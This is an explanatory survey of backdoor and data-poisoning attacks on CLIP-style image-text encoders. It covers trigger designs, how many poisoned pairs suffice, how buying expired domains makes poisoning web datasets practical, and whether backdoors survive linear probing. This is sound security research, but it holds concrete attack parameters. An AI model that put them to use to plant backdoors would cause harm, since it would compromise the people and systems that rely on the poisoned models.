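# Backdoors in CLIP-style vision-language encoders: what survives zero-shot use, linear probing and fine-tuning

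## What are CLIP-style encoders, and how can a backdoor get into one?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar numerical representations. OpenAI published it in 2021. Connecting an image network of this kind to a language model is still the dominant way to build a chatbot that accepts pictures, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026).

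The training data come from the open web, and nobody reads through them. An attacker who slips some doctored image-caption pairs into the data can therefore teach the network to treat any image carrying a certain pattern as, say, a banana, while handling ordinary images normally. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the pattern its trigger. Whether the backdoor still works after someone adapts the network to their own task depends on which parts of the network the adaptation changes.

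### Two encoders and one loss

An encoder turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each ends in a layer that maps into the same space, so CLIP can compare image and text embeddings directly. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original models on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

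Training goes batch by batch. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of an image with a caption, and only N of them are real. The loss, the number that training pushes down, measures how badly the two encoders pick out the real ones. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write it like this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

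Here $I_j$ is the embedding of the j-th image and $T_k$ is the embedding of the k-th caption, both scaled to length 1. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity for vectors of length 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that stretches the differences between similarities; Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it. Each fraction in the first sum is the probability that the model matches an image with its own caption out of all the captions in the batch, and each fraction in the second sum is the probability that it matches a caption with its own image. The loss is called symmetric because it covers both directions.

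Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes each training step a bit like a classification exam with 32,768 classes and one example of each. (SigLIP, a popular relative of CLIP, drops the competition within the batch and scores every pair separately with a sigmoid function, as *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) notes.)

A batch of two shows the arithmetic, and also how poison works. Suppose one pair is honest, a photo of a dog with the caption "a dog on a beach". The other is poisoned: a photo of a street with a small patch of noise stuck on it, and the caption "a photo of a banana". Early in training the similarities might be these:

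| | "a dog on a beach" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Street photo with patch | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With τ = 0.1, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the scores become 3, 1, 2 and 1. The model matches the dog photo to its own caption with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and the street photo to the banana caption with probability e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27. It matches the dog caption to its photo with probability 0.73, and the banana caption to the street photo with probability 0.50. The negative logarithms of these four probabilities are 0.13, 1.31, 0.31 and 0.69, and their sum divided by 2N = 4 gives a loss of 0.61.

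More than half of that comes from the street photo. If training shifts the street photo's embedding until its similarity is 0.4 to the banana caption and 0 to the dog caption, the four probabilities become 0.88, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95, and the loss drops to 0.06. The formula treats false and true captions the same way. If the data contain many such pairs, with the patch on different photos, the patch is the only visible feature they share, so the image encoder comes to rely on it.

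Carlini and Terzis (2021) point out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that training could reduce the loss just as much by changing only the text encoder, so that the banana caption's embedding moves towards the street photo's. They wanted the image encoder to change, so they paired their poisoned images with many different captions about the target. Moving the embeddings of one kind of image is then easier than moving those of all the captions.

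### One chosen image, or any image with the trigger

Two attacks work this way, and their results are easy to confuse. In targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs one image with many captions about the wrong class so that the model misclassifies that image. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds the same trigger to many different images and pairs them with captions about the wrong class, so that the model misclassifies any image with the trigger. Targeted poisoning is much easier, so the amount of poisoned data it needs is a poor guide to how much a backdoor needs.

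A working backdoor shows up in the embeddings. Bansal and colleagues added a trigger to each of 500 ordinary photos and measured how far each embedding moved, on a scale where 0 means no change and 2 means that the two embeddings have nothing in common. The average shift was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in the poisoned model, where the triggered images formed their own cluster. Carlini and Terzis also found that triggered images were close together in their poisoned model, where two of them had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with roughly 0.1 for two ordinary images.

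### The four standard triggers

Most studies of CLIP backdoors use triggers from older work on ordinary image classifiers. Bansal and colleagues tested four triggers, always with "banana" as the target label. The trigger settings matter because the same name can refer to rather different patterns.

The BadNet trigger is a visible patch. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced it with a street-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker on it. The CLIP version is a 16 × 16 pixel square of random noise, placed at random in the image. It covers about half a percent of a 224 × 224 image.

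*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended trigger, which covers the whole image. To apply it, Bansal and colleagues mixed 80% of the original picture with 20% of a noise pattern.

WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. It lays a coarse grid of control points over the image, shifts the points a little in random directions, and interpolates smoothly between them. People asked to tell altered images from originals got 28% wrong with the warp and under 8% wrong with each of four earlier triggers. Nguyen and Tran used a 4 × 4 grid at strength 0.5, and found the effect nearly invisible only with fewer than 6 points per side and a strength below 0.75. Bansal and colleagues instead used 224 points per side at strength 1. On a 224-pixel image that is one control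 point per pixel, which is probably closer to a fine jitter than to a smooth bend. They also left out a training step that Nguyen and Tran had added because networks otherwise tended to learn pixel-level artefacts and ignore the warp. A CLIP result reported under the name WaNet may therefore be weak evidence about the smooth, hard-to-see distortion that made the method known.

The label-consistent attack uses a patch much like BadNet's, but the attacker puts it only on images whose captions already mention the target and leaves the captions alone. If the target is "banana", a person checking the data would find pictures of bananas with captions about bananas. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, who developed the idea for ordinary classifiers in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), found that stamping correctly labelled images was not enough. The network could recognise the object without the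 patch, so training did little to teach it the patch. They had to distort the images first to make them hard to recognise.

Bansal and colleagues skipped the distortion, and the attack still made CLIP classify 84% of triggered images as bananas. They did not test why. One plausible reason is that many web images with "banana" in the caption show the fruit badly or not at all, so the patch helps the model match those images to the right captions.

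### Who plants the backdoor

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker who can only put files on the web could ensure that some end up in a training set. Large image-text datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve any image from the old address. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million pairs, for $60 a year.

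The captions are fixed in the list, so this attacker cannot write "a photo of a banana" under a picture of a street. But they can buy domains that host images whose captions already mention bananas, and put the street photo there instead. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this kind of image swap on a local copy of LAION-400M, though for targeted poisoning rather than to plant a trigger. They looked for signs that anyone had bought domains for this purpose and found none, and six of the datasets they examined have since adopted integrity checks.

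A backdoor may get into an encoder without an attacker. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web, and showed that a popular open model had learned it. Bansal and colleagues assumed CC3M was clean before they added their own poison.

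Other attackers supply a trained network that already contains the backdoor. Gu and colleagues (2017) studied the case where a user downloads a pretrained model from a public repository and retrains it for a new task. They trained a backdoored classifier for American traffic signs, retrained it on Swedish ones, and found that the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) extended the attack to self-supervised encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. In that paper, the attacker is either a dishonest provider or a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it.

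An attacker in that position does not need captions. Jia and colleagues directly adjust the encoder's weights (the numbers a network learns in training) so that the embeddings of triggered images land near those of a few reference photos of the target class, while the embeddings of ordinary images stay where they were. This moves triggered images towards the embeddings of other images, whereas caption poisoning moves them towards the embeddings of text. The difference will matter for any classifier trained only on images.

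The experiments also differ in when the model sees the poisoned data. A model poisoned from scratch sees the poisoned pairs throughout pretraining, as happens when an attacker plants them on the web. Bansal and colleagues did this with CC3M, in 64 passes over the data. A model poisoned by fine-tuning starts out clean and is then trained briefly on data that includes poisoned pairs. The same group trained OpenAI's public CLIP model for five more passes on 500,000 pairs, a small share of them poisoned. Afterwards the trigger worked on 94.6% of images, and accuracy on ordinary images had fallen only from 59.6% to 58.4%.

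Poisoning a pretrained encoder through fine-tuning is the natural way to study an attacker who republishes weights, and it also takes less compute than training from scratch. Carlini and Terzis put a single from-scratch run on CC3M at roughly 100 GPU-hours, while Radford and colleagues needed 18 days on 592 GPUs to train one of their largest models on 400 million pairs. Poisoned examples can also make up a much larger share of the data in fine-tuning. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, altered 10% of the images in their fine-tuning data, whereas Bansal and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of CC3M. A backdoor may therefore be easy to remove after one kind of poisoning but not after another.

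### Four ways to use the encoder

Whoever ends up with the poisoned model will want to do something with it. The options differ in what changes and in what decides the class at the end:

| Use | New data | Weights that change | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | None, only class names | None | The text encoder |
| Linear probe | Labelled images | A new linear classifier | The new classifier |
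| Supervised fine-tuning | Labelled images | The image encoder and a new classifier | The new classifier |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | Image-caption pairs | Both encoders | The text encoder, in zero-shot use afterwards |

For zero-shot classification, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a banana", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and assigns an image to the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues observe that this is a linear classifier in which the text encoder supplies one vector per class. A linear probe has the same form but learns its class vectors from labelled images, with the image encoder frozen.

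Switching from zero-shot classification to a linear probe can affect a backdoor. The poison pulled the embeddings of triggered images towards those of sentences about bananas. A zero-shot classifier compares images with the embedding of such a sentence, while a linear probe compares them with a direction it learned by separating photos of bananas from other photos. These two directions may not agree.

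Both kinds of fine-tuning change the image encoder, which contains the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the text encoder. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, trained the image encoder on 50,000 labelled photos, 50 from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. Contrastive fine-tuning continues training with the CLIP loss on clean image-text pairs, sometimes with an extra self-supervised term, and preserves the link between images and text. Users can also combine these steps, and an ordinary example is training a linear probe on a contrastively fine-tuned encoder.

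### What the percentages count

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. It is only comparable between models used in the same way. The CC3M models of Bansal and colleagues score about 19% on ImageNet zero-shot and about 40% with a linear probe because the probe's classifier is trained on labelled examples, not because the encoder has improved.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. Turner and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class. This matters with ten classes, where including those images would give a model with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%. It hardly matters with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, since a target class such as banana makes up only 50 of the 50,000 validation images. Targeted poisoning uses a different denominator.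 Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction of them that misclassified the chosen image.

Carlini and Terzis also use the backdoor z-score, which doesn't require a classifier. It takes the average similarity between pairs of triggered images, subtracts the average for pairs of ordinary images, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the ordinary similarities. It needs fewer trained models for a stable estimate, but it measures only how closely triggered images cluster, not which class a given classifier will assign them.

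A low ASR can also mean that the encoder has stopped working. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has an ASR of 0.1% and a clean accuracy of 0.1%.

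## How many poisoned image-caption pairs are enough?

A few hundred poisoned pairs among three million can plant a working backdoor in a CLIP model, and one group did it with 75. Making a model misclassify a single chosen image takes fewer pairs, sometimes only three. In these experiments, the poison was present throughout pretraining, and researchers tested the models zero-shot without trying to filter the data or repair the model.

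With about 0.01% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 50% of the time in one study and 100% in another. Nearly all the experiments also used datasets far smaller than the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP, so estimates for a dataset that size depend heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed share of the data.

### The experiments of 2021

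Carlini and Terzis ran the first experiments, using an open-source version of CLIP with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the image encoder. They trained it on the 3 million image-caption pairs in CC3M and, for some tests, on 15 million captioned photos from the YFCC collection.

They began with targeted poisoning. They picked a random photo and a random incorrect class from ImageNet's 1,000, then added between 1 and 512 copies of the photo to the training data, each with a caption about that class. Across 32 models, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with three such pairs in 3 million. With 15 pairs in 15 million, it succeeded 20% of the time. An earlier attack by Carlini on semi-supervised learning, where a classifier trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images, had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share a thousand times larger.

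The backdoor experiments took more compute because Carlini and Terzis could test several chosen photos in the same model, but only one backdoor. They trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Their text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, but the results they plot start at 150 pairs, which is 0.005%. The trigger was a 16 × 16 checkerboard patch in the upper left corner, in both training and testing.

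With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the zero-shot classifier assigned triggered images to the target class about half the time. None of the poisoned models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy on ordinary images. The trigger could fool the zero-shot classifier without fooling a linear probe, and Carlini and Terzis did not explain why.

### Why the captions vary

Carlini and Terzis gave their poisoned images many different captions, which they found by searching the training data for the name of the target class. A search for "basketball" finds captions about players with balls, but also one about a hoop on the side of a house. The method is crude, but enough of the captions fit for the attack to work.

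The 300 poisoned pairs use varied captions to push the change into the image encoder, since the text encoder would have to move 300 embeddings instead of one. The captions are also copies of real ones, so most of them appear elsewhere in the data with real photos of the target class, and moving their embeddings away from those photos would increase the loss there. It is easier to change the image encoder so that any image with the patch lands where those captions already are, because that one change lowers the loss on all 300 pairs.

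Nobody has shown how varied the poisoned captions must be, and they may need less variety than this argument implies. Bansal and colleagues used stock sentences such as "a photo of a banana" instead of captions from the web, and their image encoders learned the trigger very well.

The accidental backdoor in CC3M is a more extreme case. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar birthday cake pictures with the same caption, about 0.03% of the data. To test whether models had learned them as a trigger, they used optimisation to reconstruct a cake-like pattern from a trained model and pasted it onto ImageNet photos. Their own CC3M model then matched 92% of the photos to the cake caption, and a public model trained on a related set of 12 million pairs matched 99%.

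An optimised pattern can fool a clean model too, so the researchers repeated the procedure twice with "great white shark" as the target, and it worked on only 45% and 13% of photos. The comparison is slightly uneven because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random values. Still, a single repeated caption seems to have been enough.

### What makes a patch easier to learn

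Success rates vary a lot from one training run to the next, which is why Carlini and Terzis needed so many models. For their follow-up experiments they switched to the backdoor z-score, which gave usable estimates from 8 models per setting. Writing $u \oplus bd$ for an image $u$ with the trigger added, they define it as

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{Mean}_{u,v}\langle f(u\oplus bd),f(v\oplus bd)\rangle-\operatorname{Mean}_{u,v}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{Var}_{u,v}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}$$

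where $u$ and $v$ range over the images in a test set. The printed formula divides by the variance, but the reported scores only make sense with the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Carlini and Terzis describe the gap in similarity between triggered and ordinary pairs at 0.01% poisoning (0.78 against 0.1) as five standard deviations. One standard deviation is then about 0.14. Dividing the gap by the variance would give a score of about 37, whereas the scores they quote lie between 0 and 6.

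They also treat the score as a direct measure of attack success, which slightly overstates what it shows. The poisoning rate that produced a gap of five standard deviations led to a success rate of only about 50%.

Whether fixed or random placement of the patch worked better depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With only 75 pairs, a patch that was always in the same corner reached a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions scored almost zero. Above roughly 300 pairs, random placement produced a much stronger backdoor. With random placement, the patch also worked anywhere in the image, whereas a model trained with the patch in only one corner responded less when it appeared elsewhere.

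With 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 × 2 patch had no effect, a 4 × 4 patch had some, and a 16 × 16 patch worked significantly better. Larger patches brought no clear gain, and a 32 × 32 patch may have been slightly worse.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger. One with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and at 30 million every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Carlini and Terzis couldn't afford to test anything bigger. CLIP's largest image encoders have hundreds of millions of parameters, so applying the trend to them means extrapolating well beyond the tested range.

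### Why later studies came closer to 100%

Bansal and colleagues trained three models on CC3M with 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs, and the trigger worked on 95.26%, 98.1% and 99.94% of images respectively. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis had reached 50% with 300 pairs, four times as many as the smallest of these sets. Huang and colleagues reached 100% with a patch on 0.01% of the data. They describe this as a successful reproduction of Carlini and Terzis's result, although their success rate is twice as high.

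The three set-ups differ in quite a few ways:

| | Carlini and Terzis | Huang and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the data | 3 million | 2.3 million | 3 million |
| Poisoned pairs | 300 | about 230 | 300 |
| Attack success rate | about 50% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Passes over the data | 30 | 30 | 64 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW | AdamW |
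| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| False captions | Found in the training data | Templates | Templates |
| Patch | Checkerboard | Black and white pixels | Random noise |
| Target class | Random | Banana | Banana |

Small batches and long training may help, but they can't be necessary. Bansal and colleagues used smaller batches than Carlini and Terzis, so each poisoned pair made up a larger part of its batch, and they updated their model's weights about 1.5 million times, against 88,000. But Huang and colleagues reached 100% with the same batch size and number of passes as Carlini and Terzis.

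The optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights, is a better candidate. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, while AdamW adjusts the step for each weight according to how large its recent gradients were. This can help a network learn from rare features, such as a patch on one image in ten thousand. Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate five times higher than Carlini and Terzis did. If the optimiser explains the difference, the later figures are more realistic, because OpenAI also trained the original CLIP with AdamW.

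The captions and the target class could matter just as much. Bansal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained models to match triggered images with the kind of sentences that a zero-shot classifier uses. Carlini and Terzis avoided such sentences in their backdoor experiments, so as not to assume that the attacker knows what the classifier uses. Their target was a random ImageNet class, and many of those are obscure animals or tools that CC3M rarely mentions. Huang and colleagues chose "banana" partly because it appears often in CC3M. These differences would fit the 2021 results, where triggered images clustered tightly but reached the target only half the time.

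No study has changed these settings one at a time, so the explanation is still uncertain. Bansal and colleagues also trained only one model for each number of poisoned pairs, so the difference between 95% and 98% could be due to chance.

The high figures are for a visible patch on a ResNet-50. For other triggers, Huang and colleagues did a rough search for the lowest poisoning rate that worked well and chose 0.1%, ten times the rate behind those figures. At 0.1%, the success rate on CC3M was 76% for a blended image, 84% for WaNet's warp and 79% for a colour filter. When the image encoder was a vision transformer, the patch still worked on 99.8% of images at that rate, but WaNet's success rate fell to 12%. The label-consistent attack, with a poisoning rate of 0.07% for both encoders, fell from 95% to 19%. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the victim will train therefore can't count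 on the subtler triggers.

### A number or a share?

For a dataset of 400 million pairs, 0.01% means 40,000 poisoned pairs. If what counts is the number, a few hundred might do.

Carlini and Terzis tested this by shrinking CC3M while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score hardly changed between 50,000 and 3 million total pairs, although the poisoned share dropped from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed high up to a million total pairs and declined at two and three million. They concluded that the dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as it contains enough poisoned samples.

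A minimum poisoned share of about 0.01% would explain their curves equally well. The 300 pairs never made up less than 0.01% of the data, while the 75 pairs fell below that level at a dataset size of 750,000.

The results of Bansal and colleagues count against any fixed minimum of that size, since 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million (0.0025%) worked 95% of the time. The same group also put 1,500 poisoned pairs into datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million, and success stayed between 98.9% and 99.9%. This is weak evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, because success was so close to 100% in every case that the test could hardly have shown a difference.

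The number of poisoned pairs might matter more than their share of the dataset because training runs for a fixed number of passes, so each poisoned pair gets the same number of chances to change the weights however large the dataset is. Extra clean images don't contain the patch, so they don't contradict what the model has learned about it. They only add time between poisoned examples.

In targeted poisoning, by contrast, if the chosen image shows a dog, every additional dog photo with a correct caption pulls similar images back towards "dog". This might be why 15 pairs in 15 million did worse than 3 in 3 million, even though the share was the same. But with 32 models per setting, the difference between 40% and 20% is less than two standard errors, so it may be noise.

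Experiments on smaller datasets suggest that a large share of poisoned pairs isn't enough by itself. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tested an undefended CLIP model as a baseline for their own defence. With 150 poisoned pairs in a million (0.015%), a coloured patch in the corner triggered the backdoor on 78% of images. With 90 in 100,000 (0.09%), six times the share, it did so on about 40%. The two runs also differed in batch size and number of passes over the data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

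The baselines in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) show an even bigger contrast. Poisoning 5,000 of a million pairs (0.5%) with the BadNet patch gave a 93% attack success rate. Poisoning 5% of COCO and of Visual Genome, which each have a little over 100,000 images, gave 31% and 7%. Since 5% of either dataset is at least 5,000 pairs, neither the number nor the share of poisoned pairs explains the lower success rates.

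The models trained on the small datasets didn't learn the small patch, but they could learn a backdoor, since the Blended trigger, which covers the whole image, worked on 93% and 87% of images. Perhaps they had too little training, because the same number of passes over a smaller dataset means fewer updates. Carlini and Terzis saw no such weakness with 50,000 pairs, but they measured the backdoor with the z-score, which would be high even if the triggered images had clustered in the wrong place.

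The evidence from language models is clearer. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Larger models trained on more data were still vulnerable to the same number, even though those samples made up a smaller share of the training data. This is only an analogy for CLIP, which trains with a different loss, but it agrees with most of the CLIP results.

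### Poisoning at web scale

Carlini and colleagues poisoned a full CLIP training run on 400 million image-caption pairs, without using a trigger. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their local copy of LAION-400M and trained one model on it for 32 passes. They left all captions unchanged and replaced only images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. In 60% of cases, the model put the chosen image into the wrong class they had picked for it. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify harmless images as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

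No one appears to have published the same experiment with a backdoor. Huang and colleagues seem to have run the largest from-scratch tests with a trigger, on CC12M and RedCaps, which have about 12 million pairs each. A patch on 0.01% of the data worked on 100% of images with CC12M and on 96.9% with RedCaps. They kept the share of poisoned pairs constant rather than the number, which came to around a thousand, so the results don't show whether 300 would have been enough. Bansal and colleagues backdoored a 400-million-pair model, but they added the poison in a short fine-tuning run after clean pretraining, so their result doesn't show how many poisoned pairs are enough when training from scratch.

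An outsider could certainly get hold of enough images. In August 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in popular datasets had expired and were for sale, and how many images $1,000 would buy:

| Dataset | Pairs | Share for $1,000 | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| CC12M | 12 million | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
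| COYO-700M | 747 million | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |

COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the domains expired during that time.

An attacker who buys a domain can only poison copies of the dataset that are downloaded afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message instead of images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. CC3M, the dataset used in most of the experiments above, was downloaded at least 29 times a month.

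The harder constraint is finding enough images whose fixed captions already mention the target. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, a study of attacks through captions, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 suitable captions in a collection of a million pairs. A dataset of 400 million pairs has many more, but Carlini and colleagues still chose ten classes that appeared in several captions of images they could control.

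This attacker therefore needs to know whether a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed share of the dataset. If a few hundred pairs are enough at any scale, the 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues replaced would be plenty for a backdoor with a common target class. If it takes 0.01% of LAION-400M, the attacker needs about 40,000 images whose captions are all about the same thing, which is a fifth of all the images that $1,000 would have bought.

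## Does a backdoor that works zero-shot also work under a linear probe?

A backdoor that works zero-shot often fails under a linear probe. When researchers poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it, a small patch made the zero-shot classifier label 97% of images as bananas, but a linear probe on the same encoder gave only 0.19% that label. In a model trained from scratch on poisoned data, however, a similar patch worked against the probe on 90% of images, and a specially optimised trigger also worked against a probe on OpenAI's CLIP.

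A triggered image has the same embedding in zero-shot use and under a linear probe, because training the probe does not change the encoder. A backdoor that fails under the probe is therefore still in the encoder, and would work again if someone used that encoder zero-shot.

### Zero-shot success hardly depends on the picture

In the poisoned model of Bansal and colleagues, the Blended trigger moved an image's embedding by 1.62 on average, compared with 0.4 in a clean model. Their measure is the distance

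$$d(u,v)=2-2\langle u,v\rangle$$

which, for embeddings of length 1, is the square of the ordinary straight-line distance. A distance of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an angle of about 37 degrees, and 1.62 to a similarity of 0.19 and an angle of about 79 degrees. The noise pattern thus moves the embedding a little in any model, but in the poisoned one the embedding loses most of what it had in common with that of the original photo.

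If the content of the photo has so little effect, the trigger should also work on pictures that are hard for the model to classify. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BadCLIP++*. They started from OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained it for 10 more passes on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned with "banana" as the target label. They compared their new attack, also called BadCLIP++, with twelve published ones.

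They then measured zero-shot success on ImageNet and four variants. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of similar photos, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains real photos that other classifiers had misclassified.

| Test set | Accuracy of the clean model | BadNet ASR | Blended ASR | WaNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 97.00% | 99.62% | 98.37% |
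| ImageNet-V2 | 52.82% | 97.32% | 98.61% | 96.52% |
| ImageNet-R | 42.32% | 95.89% | 95.46% | 94.97% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.44% | 97.70% | 88.88% | 86.52% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.71% | 99.43% | 99.47% | 98.34% |

The clean model recognises about one in nine ImageNet-A photos, yet all three triggers work on more than 98% of the photos in that dataset. The patch works as well on drawings as on photos. Blended and WaNet lose 11 and 12 points on drawings, perhaps because faint noise or a slight warp looks different on a line drawing than on a photo.

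Printed triggers worked much less often. Liang and colleagues printed the patches as stickers, put them on fruit, vegetables, household goods and food packaging, and photographed them with two phones from different angles and in different light. The BadNet patch worked on 17.86% of the photos, and the BadCLIP++ patch, a black and white pattern like a QR code, worked on 65.03%. The near-perfect zero-shot figures therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the image file, and are weaker evidence about one who can only put a sticker on an object.

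### What happens under a probe

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis tested their poisoned models both zero-shot and with a linear probe, which they trained on the embeddings of 50,000 random ImageNet images. In targeted poisoning, the chosen image fooled the probe if and only if it fooled the zero-shot classifier. But a backdoor could work zero-shot and fail under the probe.

Later experiments on OpenAI's CLIP found a much larger difference between attacks. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also trained their probes on 50,000 ImageNet images. The BadNet patch worked on 0.18% of triggered images and the Blended trigger on 0.05%, while their own attack, BadCLIP, worked on 99.14%. Its trigger is a patch they optimised so that CLIP embeds triggered images near real photos of bananas. They concluded that the older attacks can't survive in downstream tasks.

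The 2026 experiments covered more attacks and gave similar results for the older ones:

| Attack | Zero-shot ASR | Linear probe ASR | Clean accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97.00% | 0.19% | 64.50% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 0.01% | 64.32% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 0.00% | 64.48% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 1.38% | 64.59% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 76.00% | 64.61% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.43% | 64.44% |

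A probe on the clean encoder scored 65.21%, so a user who checked only ordinary accuracy would have little reason to suspect any of these encoders.

An attack success rate near zero shows that the probe rarely labels triggered images "banana", but it doesn't show that the probe labels them correctly. It could be labeling all of them "car". Neither paper reports the probe's accuracy on triggered images.

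The figures for BadCLIP also need some caution. Both papers give the same zero-shot results for it, 58.60% clean accuracy and 98.81% attack success, so they probably tested the same poisoned encoder. Yet attack success under the linear probe was 99.14% in the first paper and only 76.00% in the second, with no explanation. It may depend heavily on how the researchers trained the probe.

The most important exception comes from Bansal and colleagues, who trained a linear probe on the image encoder of a CLIP model they had trained from scratch on data containing 1,500 BadNet examples. The trigger was an ordinary, unoptimised patch of random noise, yet the probe classified 89.81% of triggered images as "banana". The claim that ordinary triggers fail under a linear probe therefore holds for OpenAI's CLIP after a short poisoned fine-tuning run, but not for CLIP in general.

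The two kinds of model differ in how thoroughly they learned the trigger. The model trained from scratch was trained on each poisoned pair 64 times, at a peak learning rate of 0.0005. The fine-tuned models were trained on each pair 10 times at 0.000001, 500 times lower, and they started from an encoder that already had well-developed representations of bananas and other concepts. Poisoning from scratch may build the trigger into the encoder's representation of a banana, while light fine-tuning may shift the embedding of a triggered image just enough to make the target text its closest match. This can't fully explain the difference, because Carlini and Terzis also poisoned their models from scratch and found some that passed the probe test.

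### Test sets without bananas

People often train a probe for a task unrelated to the attacker's target. Liang and colleagues also trained probes on four datasets that contain no bananas, their target class, so they had to use substitute measures, some of which provide very little information about the backdoor.

The clearest problem is with the result on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, where the task is to name the breed of a cat or dog. The measure appears to be the share of triggered images that the probe assigns to any dog breed. Dogs make up 25 of the 37 breeds, and each breed has roughly the same number of photos, so a probe that ignored the trigger and never confused a dog with a cat would score about 68%. BadCLIP++ scored 72.91%, which Liang and colleagues present as a sign that its backdoor carries over to related classes.

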